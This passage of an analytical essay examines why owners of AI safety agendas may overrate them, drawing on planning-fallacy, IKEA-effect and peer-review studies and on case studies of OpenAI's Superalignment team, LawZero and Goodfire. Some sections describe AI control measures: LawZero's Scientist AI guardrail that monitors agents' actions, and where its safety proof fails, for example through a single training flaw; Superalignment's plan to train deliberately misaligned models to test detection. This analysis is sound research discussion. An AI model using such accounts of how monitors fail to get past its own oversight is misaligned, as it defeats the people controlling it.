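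Kahneman and Tversky multiply a forecast's distance from the average by the correlation, whereas the weight *w* is the correlation squared. In the example with five agendas, *w* is 0.2 and the correlation is about 0.45. The two methods agree because they start from different numbers. Kahneman and Tversky assume that people have already matched their forecast to the range of real outcomes, so an impression 1.16 standard deviations above average becomes a forecast of 4 + 1.16 × 1 = 5.16. Shrinking that forecast's distance from the average by a factor of 0.45 gives a new forecast of 4.5, as before. Applying the same factor to the raw rating of 6.6 would give about 5.2, which is too high.

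### What observers predicted

In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross tested these ideas on university students in five studies. In the first, they asked 37 students finishing an honours thesis when they would hand it in. The 33 who finished before the records stopped had predicted an average of 33.9 days and took an average of 55.5. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as poorly as possible, and fewer than half finished by that date.

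In the second study, students predicted how long they would take to finish tasks they meant to complete within the week. Their schoolwork took 10.7 days instead of the predicted 5.8, and tasks like fixing a bicycle took 9.2 instead of 5.0. Buehler and colleagues told some of the students that the study was checking the accuracy of their predictions, which gave them a reason to be realistic, but their forecasts were just as optimistic as the others'. On average, students were 74% sure of meeting their forecast for schoolwork, but 37% of them did. They seem to have believed their forecasts, so they mostly misjudged the time rather than misreported what they expected.

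In the third study, students thought aloud while making a forecast. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for getting the task done, 3% were about problems that might come up, and 1% were about trouble with earlier tasks.

Only the last study had outsiders make the forecasts. It built on the fourth, in which students had one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour, and the computer recorded when they finished. Buehler and colleagues then recruited 123 other students as observers and assigned each one a student from the fourth study's control group of 41. The observer saw that student's instructions, deadline and own forecast. Some observers also saw the student's thoughts while making the forecast, some saw how promptly the student had finished similar work, and some saw both.

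| | Average forecast | Actual | Bias | Average miss in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students doing the tutorial | 5.5 days | 6.8 days | 1.3 days too early | 1.8 days |
| Observers | 8.5 days | 6.8 days | 1.7 days too late | 2.7 days |

The observers were too pessimistic, and they weren't more accurate than the students, since the difference between the two groups' average misses wasn't statistically significant. The groups' forecasts were three days apart, with 1.3 days due to the students' optimism and 1.7 to the observers' pessimism. Anyone who took the observers' forecasts as the truth would have put the students' error at more than twice its real size.

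Selection can't explain this gap, because everyone in the fourth study got the same tutorial instead of picking one that looked quick. Nearly half of the observers, though, mentioned the student's past record, compared with one of the 41 students. Even the observers who saw only the student's thoughts and plans predicted 8.0 days, so reading a plan doesn't seem to have the same effect as making one.

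Buehler and colleagues also found a way to remove the students' average bias. In their fourth study, recalling past assignments barely helped. But students who also worked out when they'd finish if they behaved as usual, and described how that might happen, predicted 7.0 days on average and took 7.0. Their individual forecasts were still off by 1.9 days on average, about as much as everyone else's. The exercise had made some students too pessimistic, and their errors offset those of students who were still too optimistic.

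People may learn little from a failed forecast. Students who finished later than they had predicted tended to blame temporary causes specific to that task, which gave them little reason to change their next forecast.

A research agenda differs greatly from an hour's tutorial. It may take decades or never succeed, and the people judging it may have money and reputations at stake. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* is therefore much better evidence that a gap can exist without selection or self-interest than it is of the gap's size. However, the later paper *Backward planning* cites studies that found the same underestimation in many personal, academic and work-related tasks.

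### Five things that must all go right

Sufficiency claims are especially exposed to this kind of planning error. For a lever to make advanced AI safe enough by itself, the method has to work on the systems researchers test it on. It has to keep working on much more capable ones, and the companies building those systems have to adopt it. It has to be ready before the dangerous systems are. And it has to cover every serious threat, including misuse by people. If each condition has an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the chance that they all do is

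0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

An owner could sincerely answer "probably" to all five questions and then, without multiplying the probabilities, also answer "probably" when asked whether the lever is sufficient. The right answer would be "probably not". To be 80% confident that the lever is sufficient, the owner would need to be almost 96% confident that each condition holds.

Small differences on each condition also compound into a large difference overall. With five conditions, an owner who gives each one 90% gets 59% overall, while an outsider who gives each one 70% gets 17%. If they discussed any one condition, they might conclude that they more or less agree.

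Critics can misuse this arithmetic by splitting a plan into more and more steps, which makes almost anything look hopeless. Ten conditions at 90% each multiply to 35%. People also easily forget that each probability should be conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. Companies are more likely to adopt a method that works and scales, so the later conditions may have higher probabilities than they would in isolation. With 80% for the first condition and 90% for each of the other four, the total is 52%.

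The multiplication is also a poor measure of whether a method is useful. A method that meets the first four conditions and covers half the threats could prevent a great deal of harm, even though it isn't sufficient.

### Superalignment

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, put this kind of forecast to an unusually public test in July 2023. Its *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team to work on keeping AI systems much smarter than people under human control, with the goal of solving "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". Leike would lead the team with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and the team would get 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured so far. Leike wrote on Twitter that this was probably more than humanity had spent on alignment research in total, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment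 Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it at enormous scale to work out how to align superintelligence. To make that first system trustworthy, they would use AI to help people judge work too difficult for them to judge alone, and would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in a model's internal computations. They would also deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether their methods caught them.

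OpenAI hedged the announcement. It called the goal incredibly ambitious, said success wasn't guaranteed, and said that managing the risks would also require new institutions for governing AI. A footnote added that solving the problem would include convincing the machine learning and safety communities that it had been solved. Aiming to solve one large problem by a set date is a much weaker claim than "the only path".

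Outsiders doubted the first of the five conditions. According to the South China Morning Post, Connor Leahy, an AI safety advocate, told reporters at the launch that the plan was fundamentally flawed because the initial human-level system might run amok before anyone could make it work on safety. When Filan raised a similar objection, Leike answered that nobody could yet say in which order AI systems would acquire useful and dangerous skills, and that researchers could measure both.

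Leike also told Filan that the team chose four years because it wanted an ambitious goal that felt achievable and would still be useful if AI advanced very fast. He then worked backwards from the deadline. After three years the automated researcher should be mostly done, and after two the team should know which techniques would align it, leaving mainly engineering. None of this drew on how long comparable research had taken. This is a clear example of the inside view, although a goal is not quite a forecast, since people often set goals they don't expect to meet.

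He acknowledged several ways the team could miss the deadline. AI might progress too slowly to provide a capable enough research assistant, though the team would then have more time. It might also progress so fast that four years was too long. If the methods turned out harder than expected, the team would have to tell the public. He still thought alignment "very tractable", and said he had become significantly more optimistic over the previous two years.

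The team lasted about ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other, and OpenAI told the remaining staff of about 25 that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, citing half a dozen anonymous sources, that the team never received anything close to the promised 20%. It worked from a regular quarterly budget, and OpenAI's leadership routinely refused its requests for more. The team published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but a source said the shortage of computing power had held up its more ambitious ideas.

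Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, then described a different approach to safety, based on tight feedback loops, rigorous testing and strong security. Kahn's summary was that OpenAI would put much more emphasis on testing the models it was developing and less on theoretical ways to make future ones safe.

Kahn's evidence that the team was short of computing power is fairly strong, since Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get it. The evidence that OpenAI broke its promise is slightly weaker, because one source said nobody had told the team whether 20% meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. On the last reading, a small first-year budget was compatible with the pledge, though OpenAI could hardly fulfil the pledge for a team it had dissolved. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's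 request for comment.

What does this say about the team's forecast? It's tempting to count Superalignment as one more overoptimistic plan, but its end didn't test the technical claim. The team's first milestone was due in mid-2025, a year after OpenAI closed it, and the four years themselves run until mid-2027. Its chance of success was really a product:

P(success) = P(support lasts) × P(success, given that support lasts).

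Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team had a 50% chance of keeping its support and a 40% chance of succeeding if it did. Its overall chance of success was then 20%, ignoring the small chance of succeeding without support. If the team assumed its support would last and announced 40%, it would have been wrong by 20 percentage points without misjudging anything about alignment. The events of 2024 provide evidence about the chance of keeping support, but almost none about the chance of succeeding with it.

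This can be called a planning error if the team was forecasting that it would solve the problem by 2027. Leike and Filan discussed how the speed of AI progress and the difficulty of the research might upset the schedule, but neither mentioned a possible boardroom fight, the kind of event planners usually leave out. If the team was claiming only that four years would be enough given a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, the claim remains untested.

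Within four months, in November, Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman. Altman soon returned, but Sutskever never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team then had even more trouble getting computing power, because it had lost the only person with enough influence to argue for it. Another said the team had had trouble from the beginning.

The departures also differ from the attrition that raises an agenda's average rating, because these people did not doubt alignment research. Leike evidently still believed in it, since he complained on leaving that it had become harder to get "this crucial research" done. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of at least six other safety researchers who had recently left OpenAI, said he had lost trust in its leadership.

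### What counts as a similar project

An owner can reasonably object that the outside view requires similar past projects, and nobody has aligned a superintelligence before. Kahneman and Tversky conceded that some forecasts, such as the date of an effective cure for leukaemia, are essentially unique, and that it is hard to find a *reference class*, the group of past cases that supplies the average, for a novel product.

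People who disagree about an agenda usually also disagree about its reference class. OpenAI's announcement described superintelligence alignment as "fundamentally a machine learning problem". If that's right, the reference class includes many problems that looked very hard and then were solved within a few years. Soares, who expected the research he favoured to take a century at the last decade's rate of progress, would have chosen a class of problems that took much longer. Each choice assumes most of what the two sides are arguing about, so citing a base rate doesn't settle the argument.

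Forecasts based on a clearly relevant record can still be wrong. The students with the computer tutorial said they typically finished similar assignments about a day before the deadline. They finished this one almost three days before a one-week deadline and almost five days before a two-week one. A forecast based on their history would have been far too pessimistic, and Buehler and colleagues didn't know why the students finished so early. Similarly, an outsider extrapolating from formal verification's slow past progress would have missed how quickly language models improved at it.

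Kahneman and Tversky suggested comparing percentage overruns when costs are hard to compare, as they are between unrelated technologies. Overruns depend on how realistic planners are, and planners in different industries have much in common. The question of how long it takes to align a superintelligence has no agreed reference class, so someone forecasting Superalignment's progress could instead ask how often a company's research team still has its promised budget after four years. That question has a much better reference class, and someone could count the cases.

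The outside view is therefore likely to be more useful for some of the five conditions than for others. Companies have often adopted or ignored safety methods, and research programmes have often finished late or lost their funding, so past cases can inform estimates of adoption and timing. There is much less evidence on whether a new method will work on systems that don't exist yet. Owners' detailed knowledge is most useful for that question, and an outsider who knows only the base rates has little basis for correcting them.

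## Personal attachment and career capital in one method

Researchers who join an agenda write papers, release tools and become known for the method. People tend to overvalue what they have made themselves, and skills and a reputation in one method make it hard to leave. Both can widen the gap between owners' and outsiders' ratings of the approach.

### What people will pay for their own work

Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012), in *The IKEA Effect*, measured attachment by letting people buy what they had just made. In the first experiment, they randomly assigned 52 university students either to assemble a plain IKEA storage box or to inspect a finished one. Each student then bid for the box, and the researchers drew a price at random. Students who had bid at least that price paid it and kept the box, so nobody could gain by bidding more or less than they thought the box was worth.

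Builders bid 78 cents on average and non-builders 48 cents, a premium of 63%. Because there were so few students, the size of the effect is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 30-cent difference runs from about 2 to 58 cents.

In the second experiment, people folded origami frogs and cranes. They bid an average of 23 cents for their own, while other people bid 5 cents for the same pieces. The makers' bids were almost as high as the 27 cents that other people bid for origami folded by experts.

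People might bid high for their own cranes because they want a souvenir, not because they misjudge what the cranes are worth to others. To check this, Norton and colleagues asked another 14 students to bid for their own cranes and to guess what the average student would bid. They bid 19 cents and guessed 21, so they seem to have thought that other people would like the cranes as much as they did. The sample is tiny, but this is the result that matters most for AI safety, where the question is whether owners misjudge what their agenda is worth to everyone else. The students had little reason to exaggerate, so the experiment mostly measured what the first section calls judgement, rather than presentation.

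The third experiment came close to the crossed comparison that nobody has yet made for AI safety agendas. Each person in a pair had a different small Lego set and bid on both sets. Some received their set already built, some built it, and some built it and then took it apart.

| | Bid for own set | Bid for partner's set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already built | $0.32 | $0.26 | $0.06 |
| Built it | $0.84 | $0.42 | $0.42 |
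| Built it, then took it apart | $0.43 | $0.29 | $0.14 |

Only the middle difference was statistically significant. Merely having a set had little effect, as did building one and then taking it apart. A final experiment with 39 people gave a similar result for unfinished work. Those who assembled a whole storage box bid $1.46 for it, while those who had to stop two steps from the end bid $0.59. Because Norton and colleagues randomly assigned who built what, selection can't explain these results.

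An AI safety agenda is more like the unfinished box, since nobody has finished making advanced AI safe. But agendas contain many finished things, such as published methods, benchmarks and working software. If the Lego result carries over, researchers should be more attached to these than to the agenda as a whole. An owner could easily mistake pride in a finished tool for evidence that the larger plan will work.

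Norton and colleagues also suggested that shared projects may weaken the effect, because no single contributor made the whole thing. If so, the originator of an agenda would be more attached to it than someone who joined the team last year. They didn't test this. Everything in their experiments was also cheap and quick to make, so the 63% premium doesn't show how much to discount a research agenda after ten years' work.

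### Circus acts

Justin Berg, a Stanford professor unrelated to the AE Studio survey, studied professionals judging their own creative work. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea*, his 2016 study drew on 339 circus professionals from 43 countries: 177 performers who created acts, 120 managers and 42 people who did both. It also included 150 people with no connection to the circus. Every participant watched ten videos and predicted what percentage of the public would like each one, share it and go to see the act.

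Berg then showed the videos to 13,248 members of the public, one video each. They rated the act, and could also share the video and give the performers part of a small cash bonus. This let him compare each forecast with how the audience responded.

Lee (2016) reported for Stanford's business school that circus creators overestimated how well their own videos would do but judged other people's acts more accurately than managers did. Managers tended to undervalue unusual acts, including some of the biggest hits. They were no better than people from outside the circus, even though most had once been creators. According to a passage from Adam Grant's *Originals*, reproduced in Writing for Your Life's *Run It By Your Peers*, creators were about twice as accurate as managers at predicting how often the public would share someone else's video.

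Unlike the Lego experiment, this one doesn't isolate the effect of attachment. Performers presumably submitted acts they already rated highly, so selection could explain some of their optimism. Berg did randomize a follow-up experiment, but it tested judgements of other people's ideas. Some participants invented products and others wrote criteria for judging products, then everyone ranked the same four product ideas. The best idea was also highly unusual, and the inventors were more likely to rank it first.

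The best forecasters in Berg's study were performers who had entered the same contest, and so were rivals of a sort. This complicates the warning that owners of rival agendas make poor judges. It suggests a funder assessing an interpretability proposal should ask people who have invented other safety methods, as well as professional grantmakers. But the performers were predicting an audience's reaction, which Berg could measure. Nobody can yet check a rating of an AI safety agenda in the same way, so rivalry could distort it more.

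Creators don't overrate their ideas in every respect. Advisory Board (2020), a health-care research company, described experiments in which students underestimated how original their own ideas were, though they correctly sensed that their later ideas were more original than their first ones. But originality isn't the same as value, so the inventor of a safety method could underestimate how new it is and still overestimate how much danger it would remove.

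### What it costs to change agendas

Even a researcher with no sentimental attachment to a method may have good reasons to stay with it. *Career capital* is the skills, reputation and contacts that raise a person's future productivity or pay. Some of it is portable, so an interpretability researcher who moves to evaluations can still program and run experiments on language models. But they would lose much of the benefit of knowing which interpretability techniques fail and why, and they would lose far more career capital by moving into treaty design.

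Each choice of topic also affects the next one. *Search strategies along the academic lifecycle* proposes that scientists build on the expertise, reputation and contacts they already have, so their work narrows once they find the niche they become known for. The paper also proposes that their work broadens again late in their careers, when they have less reputation to gain from the niche and less to lose by trying another.

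The largest measurement of the cost of moving is *The pivot penalty in research*, which Hill, Yin and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. They examined millions of scientific papers and patents. For each paper, they compared the journals in its reference list with the journals the same researcher had cited in recent work. The size of the *pivot* was

1 − cosine similarity,

where cosine similarity measures how closely two lists match in their proportions. A researcher who draws on the same journals in the same proportions as before scores 0, and one who cites none of the old journals scores 1. For patents, Hill and colleagues compared technology categories instead.

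A paper counted as high-impact if its citations put it in the top 5% for its field and year. About 7.4% of papers with the smallest pivots reached that level, compared with about 2.2% of papers with the largest pivots, a rate 70% lower. The penalty appeared in nearly every field and had grown over five decades.

People who change direction may differ from people who stay, for example because their old work was going badly. Hill and colleagues therefore also studied outside shocks, including the COVID-19 pandemic, which drew many scientists into an unfamiliar subject at once. Scientists whose earlier work was further from COVID still did worse when they wrote about it than those whose work had been closer. This makes it more likely that the distance itself is part of the cause.

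*Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* also found that when biomedical researchers became one standard deviation more specialized, their papers received about 26% more citations. The study compared each researcher with themselves at other times, so constant differences in talent can't explain the result. The benefit was smaller for experienced researchers, but specialization didn't hurt them at any career stage the study covered.

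Seniority also matters in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, which reports that the most productive scientists changed topics less often than average in the first 12 years of their careers and more often after that. Low productivity may partly cause the early switching, since someone who gets nowhere with a topic has a good reason to try another. If senior researchers can switch more easily, as these results hint, career capital better explains why a junior researcher stays with an agenda than why its famous founder does.

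All these studies measure success mainly by citations, which is a problem when applying them to AI safety. Specialists may ignore a newcomer's good paper because they don't know the author. The penalty for newcomers could also be smaller in a new safety agenda, which may have no established specialists to compete with.

### Rational to stay

Suppose a researcher has spent eight years on interpretability. A new agenda comes along, and an hour of equally productive work on it is worth 30% more. In the new agenda, though, the researcher would be only 60% as productive. If staying is worth 1, switching is worth

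1.30 × 0.60 = 0.78.

The researcher should stay, even if they care only about reducing risk. At 60% productivity, the new agenda would have to be worth 1 / 0.60, or about 1.67, times as much as the old one for switching to break even. These figures are invented, but the penalties in Hill and colleagues' data are large enough to make them plausible.

The answer changes if the researcher can catch up. Suppose they work at 60% productivity for two years and at full productivity afterwards. Over *T* years, switching is then worth 1.30 × (*T* − 0.8), compared with *T* for staying. Switching produces more after about three and a half years, and over ten years it produces 12.0 instead of 10. So a researcher who expects the decisive period for AI safety to end within three years should stay, and one who expects it to last ten should switch. Two people who agree about both agendas and their own abilities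 can choose differently because they disagree about how much time is left.

Money and status can also keep researchers from switching agendas when switching would do more good. A researcher who switches may lose invitations, students and a salary that depended on being an expert in the old agenda. Employers add to the pressure through pay and hiring.

### From "best for me" to "sufficient"

The researcher in the example is right to say that interpretability is the best thing for them to work on, but could easily drop the "for them" and wrongly claim that it is the best thing to work on in general. A graduate student with no experience in either agenda and equal talent for both would produce 1.0 units of value in interpretability and 1.3 in the new agenda. Ten such students who took the researcher's advice and went into interpretability would produce 10 units instead of 13.

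The shortened sentence is a claim about the best use of the next researcher, the second rung of the ladder in the first section. The original sentence is about one person's skills, so it isn't on the ladder. When an outsider asks a specialist what they think is most important, the specialist may instead explain why they do the work they do.

The researcher's productivity also doesn't show that the method is sufficient, because it has no bearing on the five conditions a sufficient lever has to meet. The best interpretability researcher in the world could be right to stay in the field even if the field solved only a tenth of the problem.

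A careful researcher would probably catch these slips when they're stated this plainly, but they're harder to catch when several years of choices separate the first claim from the last.

### When a choice changes a belief

The psychologist Ziva Kunda explained in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) how wanting a conclusion can lead someone to believe it. She argued that the person searches their memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion, and accepts it only if the resulting case looks good enough to convince a dispassionate observer. They feel objective because they don't notice that wanting a different conclusion would have led them to different facts.

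One of Kunda's own experiments shows the effect. People read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine, and so had the most to lose if the claim was true, found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Among men, consumption made no such difference. The women differed only when the article described the danger as serious.

According to Kunda, motivated reasoning requires a stake in the answer and evidence ambiguous enough to support the answer the person wants. AI safety has plenty of such evidence. Nobody can show that interpretability will or won't work on a superintelligent system, so an intelligent owner can build a respectable case either way. The owner has much less room to argue about whether a particular tool found a particular flaw last month. Owners' claims about the distant future therefore deserve more suspicion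 than their claims about results.

The stake varies too. In the switching example, the researcher has no need to fool themselves, because they can admit that the new agenda is worth 1.3 times as much as theirs and still be right to stay. But if the true figure is 2, switching would be worth 1.2, which is more than staying. If the evidence fits anything from 1 to 2, a researcher who would hate to move could sincerely settle on 1.3. They would then underrate the rival agenda, perhaps without overrating their own.

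Kunda also reviewed older research on *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs. In the experiments, people tended to adjust their beliefs to fit their behaviour when they felt they had chosen it freely and could have foreseen its harm. That description seems to fit a researcher who picked one agenda out of many and would be wasting scarce years if it were the wrong one, but it fits an engineer whose manager put them on the same project much less well. If choice reshapes belief, people who chose an agenda should grow more confident in it than people assigned to it, even if both groups started with the same opinion. A test that measured their opinions at the start would also remove the effect of selection.

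One critic within the field has suggested that this kind of attachment is widespread. The critic observed that many AI safety researchers have a background in machine learning, enjoy the work, and often conclude that machine-learning research is the best way to make AI safe. A pause in AI development would take that work away, so if they oppose a pause, it's hard to tell whether they do so on the merits or because of their careers.

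The observation is plausible but isn't backed by a count of how many researchers fit it. People who already believed in machine-learning research would also be more likely to train in it, and some of them may know more about what it can do. Anyone who only wanted interesting machine-learning work could find plenty outside safety. Most researchers in AE Studio's survey seemed to favour a slowdown or pause, so career interest evidently doesn't determine their views on that question, though it may still affect which kind of safety research they favour.

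### Reviewers who know the field

Barring specialists from judging their own fields would be the obvious remedy if people favoured every project that resembled their own. Danielle Li, an economist, tested what this would do at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where committees of scientists decide which medical research gets grants.

Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, concluded that reviewers are "both better informed and more biased" about projects in their own area. She treated a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work. In a working paper on the same question, Li (2013) explained how to separate expertise from bias. A biased reviewer helps every applicant from their own area, good or bad. A well-informed reviewer helps the good applicants and hurts the weak ones. In symbols,

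chance of funding = *a* + *b* × *related* + (*c* + *e* × *related*) × *quality*,

where *related* is 1 if the reviewer works in the applicant's area and 0 otherwise. Bias appears in *b*, which raises everyone's chances equally, and expertise appears in *e*, which makes the decision depend more on quality.

Li needed a measure of quality that the grant couldn't inflate, since money helps people publish. According to Kellogg Insight, a business-school magazine that covered an early version of the study, she used publications and citations that came from the preliminary results in each application. Applicants often published those results even if they got no grant. In that version, each additional permanent committee member whose work was related to the applicant's raised the chance of funding by 3%.

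Reviewers' expertise helped slightly more than their bias hurt. Excluding closely related reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3%, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017). Li stressed that the bias still does harm, because a field that looks like a club may put off newcomers.

Li's distinction is more useful than the 3% for deciding how far to trust an owner. Suppose two interpretability projects are truly worth 4 and 6 on a ten-point scale. An outsider who can barely tell them apart rates them 4.8 and 5.2. A specialist sees most of the difference but adds 1.5 points to anything in the field, and so rates them 5.7 and 7.3. A funder choosing between these two projects should listen to the specialist, because the extra 1.5 points apply to both. But if the funder is choosing between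 the better one and an evaluations project worth 6.5, the specialist's 7.3 would lead to the wrong choice.

In *Looking across and looking beyond the knowledge frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) found that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. Their experiment, run within a real grant competition at a leading research university, randomly assigned 15 proposals to 142 evaluators and produced 2,130 scores. Foss (2014), in *Evaluating New Ideas*, contrasted this result with the folklore of funding committees, in which economists attack every project outside economics and sociologists favor projects in their own field.

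A simple explanation for the pattern is that specialists notice more flaws. An evaluations researcher might be impressed by an interpretability proposal whose central technique every interpretability researcher knows to be unreliable. Jealousy of close competitors could also explain the pattern, but Boudreau and colleagues found that it didn't fit evaluators' private interests.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Li studied ordinary NIH committees, whose members could see whose work they were funding and could argue for their field. The Boudreau experiment used blinded review, as *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) notes, so evaluators had less opportunity to favour people they knew. Specialists may judge individual papers harshly and still want their field to get more money. If so, an interpretability researcher could be too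 harsh on individual interpretability projects and too generous to interpretability as a whole.

This also casts some doubt on the usual assumption about the IAPS survey, in which specialists rated their own fields. If rating a sub-area is like reviewing a proposal, some of their scores might be too low. But it may be more like asking for a budget, in which case Li's result is the better guide.

Nobody in either study rated their own project. People did in the Lego and circus studies, and they overrated their own work compared with similar work by others. An originator's overall rating of their agenda therefore needs the largest discount. A colleague in the same field who had no part in the project may know nearly as much and have less reason to defend it. A funder considering a new interpretability tool would benefit from asking such a colleague where it fails.

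## Organizational branding and funding tied to one agenda

Organizations own agendas too, and changing course is usually harder for them than for a researcher whose skills belong to one method. An interpretability researcher can retrain, but a company founded to do interpretability has told its staff, customers and investors that interpretability matters, and would have to persuade them all to back something else. It also relies on its public claims to bring in people and money. So organizations have more reason than individuals to claim more than they believe, which is the presentation part of the gap described in the first section.

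### What being known for one thing brings

Goodfire, a San Francisco company that studies the insides of neural networks, announced a $150 million investment round in February 2026. The announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, was aimed at investors, possible customers and job applicants. It said that the company was now worth $1.25 billion, was taking on a few "design partners", and already worked with Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic. Near the end, just before inviting readers to apply for jobs, the staff explained that they had left startups and academic careers because they shared a conviction that interpretability "is the most important technical problem of our generation".

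That sentence probably works well as a recruiting notice. Someone who considers interpretability one useful technique out of six is less likely to apply, so the brand strengthens the company's tendency to hire people who rate it highly, and those people write the next announcement.

Reporters also find a single idea easier to cover than a portfolio of eight methods, because they can sum it up in a few words. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* described the work of LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, as "an AI babysitter for other AIs".

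An organization gives some of this up when it calls its approach one of several. A donor who hears that safe AI needs five layers of protection will sensibly ask who is working on the other four, and whether one of them needs the money more. Suppose two equally good organizations compete for $10 million, with these invented payoffs:

| | B is modest | B boasts |
|---|---|---|
| A is modest | A gets $5m, B gets $5m | A gets $3m, B gets $7m |
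| A boasts | A gets $7m, B gets $3m | A gets $4.5m, B gets $4.5m |

Organizations A and B each raise more money by boasting, whatever the other does. So both boast, and they end up with $4.5 million each, because some donors stop believing either of them and give the last million to something else. Both would have preferred to be modest together, but either one would raise less by being modest while the other boasted.

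One critic within the field argues that safety researchers use the language of existential risk to justify work that mainly serves commercial needs, and that investors are drawn to the word "powerful" in "powerful and dangerous". The critic gives no count of such cases, so this is only an impression. But Goodfire does pair safety with power in its aim to build "safe, powerful AI", and LawZero's founder described his approach in almost the same terms.

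### LawZero and "fundamentally safe"

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, launched LawZero in June 2025 to develop what he calls Scientist AI. Leading companies increasingly build *agents*, AI systems that pursue goals by taking actions. Scientist AI would only estimate how likely statements are to be true, and LawZero wants to use it to check the actions that agents propose.

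In its launch announcement, LawZero (2025) quoted Bengio calling its approach "not only powerful but also fundamentally safe". The organization also said its work would make dangers such as intentional misuse and loss of human control less likely. In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised it up to C$300 million, and LawZero (2026) described Scientist AI as designed to be "trustworthy and safe from inception".

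Two months earlier, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) set out the technical case. In the proposed system, software first sorts the training text, recording most of it as claims that somebody made rather than as facts. A neural network, the Predictor, then learns to assign probabilities to statements based on that record. Its training never depends on what happens after people act on its predictions, so it gets no practice at steering events.

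In the last step, a guardrail compares the predicted chance of harm from an answer or action with the chance of harm if the system does nothing. It compares them in log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Suppose the Predictor puts the chance of harm at 1% if an agent installs a software patch and at 0.1% if it doesn't. The difference is

ln(0.01 / 0.99) − ln(0.001 / 0.999) ≈ −4.6 + 6.9 = 2.3.

With a threshold of 2, the guardrail would block the patch.

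Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that is dangerous despite this guardrail. To be dangerous, it would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such patterns are rare and that nothing in training rewards them. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a disaster requires 20 underestimates, each with a 10% chance of happening by accident. If the errors are independent, the chance of all 20 is 10⁻²⁰. But if a single flaw in training would cause all 20, the chance is at least as high as the chance of that flaw. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that training doesn't push the errors in the same direction.

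Bengio and colleagues also state plainly that the proof has a narrow scope. It covers only the Predictor, and only the risk that the Predictor acquires goals of its own. It excludes misuse of an honest Predictor and harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Safety also depends on what the system could infer from its data. If nothing in the data suggested that a new compound was toxic, the Predictor could honestly rate it harmless and the guardrail would let it through. The sorting step is still a list of requirements with no finished algorithm.

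A donor who read "fundamentally safe" in 2025 would probably not have expected these exclusions, especially after seeing misuse on the list of dangers. The two documents are consistent, because a guardrail built on the Predictor might well refuse to help a terrorist, although the proof doesn't show that it would.

LawZero also didn't claim that its approach would be sufficient. "Fundamentally safe" describes one kind of system, and a safe Predictor in Montreal wouldn't stop a company elsewhere from releasing a dangerous agent without one. In the September release, LawZero expected Scientist AI to provide guardrails for existing models, speed up science and improve understanding of the risks. These expectations clearly fit *useful*, the lowest rung on the ladder of claims. *AI Safety* (2026) likewise treats Scientist AI as one layer, to be combined with independent verification and operational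 controls.

The wording got stronger as other people repeated it. In the same release, LawZero quoted Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, who described the goal as "an inherently safe artificial intelligence" that works purely from facts.

Bengio has been open about why he needs to persuade people. He told *The Guardian*, as quoted in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. He wanted to demonstrate the method so that donors, governments or AI companies would pay to train it at the scale of the leading models. If he's right, success will be expensive, and the cost will rise whenever the leading companies train a bigger model. A theorist who needs little more than a salary is under much less pressure to persuade governments or other funders.

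### Goodfire and the halved hallucinations

Goodfire wrote in its February announcement that it had halved a language model's hallucinations, the false statements it makes up, "using interpretability-informed training". *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment behind this claim, which used a 12-billion-parameter model from Google. A *probe*, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input, flags statements that are probably false. The system prompts the model to keep, retract or correct each one. Other probes score the retractions and corrections, and the model learns from the scores.

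When the finished system runs, it generates 32 possible responses to each flagged statement, picks one using the probes, and inserts it into the text. Hallucinations fell by 58%, which Prasad and colleagues divide into three parts:

| Where the reduction came from | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model hallucinated less by itself | 10 |
| Seeing corrections in its text made the model hallucinate less afterwards | 35 |
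| Corrections and retractions resolved hallucinations already made | 13 |

For every 100 false statements the original model makes, the trained model makes 90 on its own and 42 with the whole system around it. With the same monitor and its own corrections inserted, the original model already makes about 31 fewer, so training accounts for at most about 27 of the full system's 58-statement reduction. "By half" is accurate and slightly understated, but "using interpretability-informed training" gives the training too much of the credit, since a customer who took only the trained model would get a 10% reduction.

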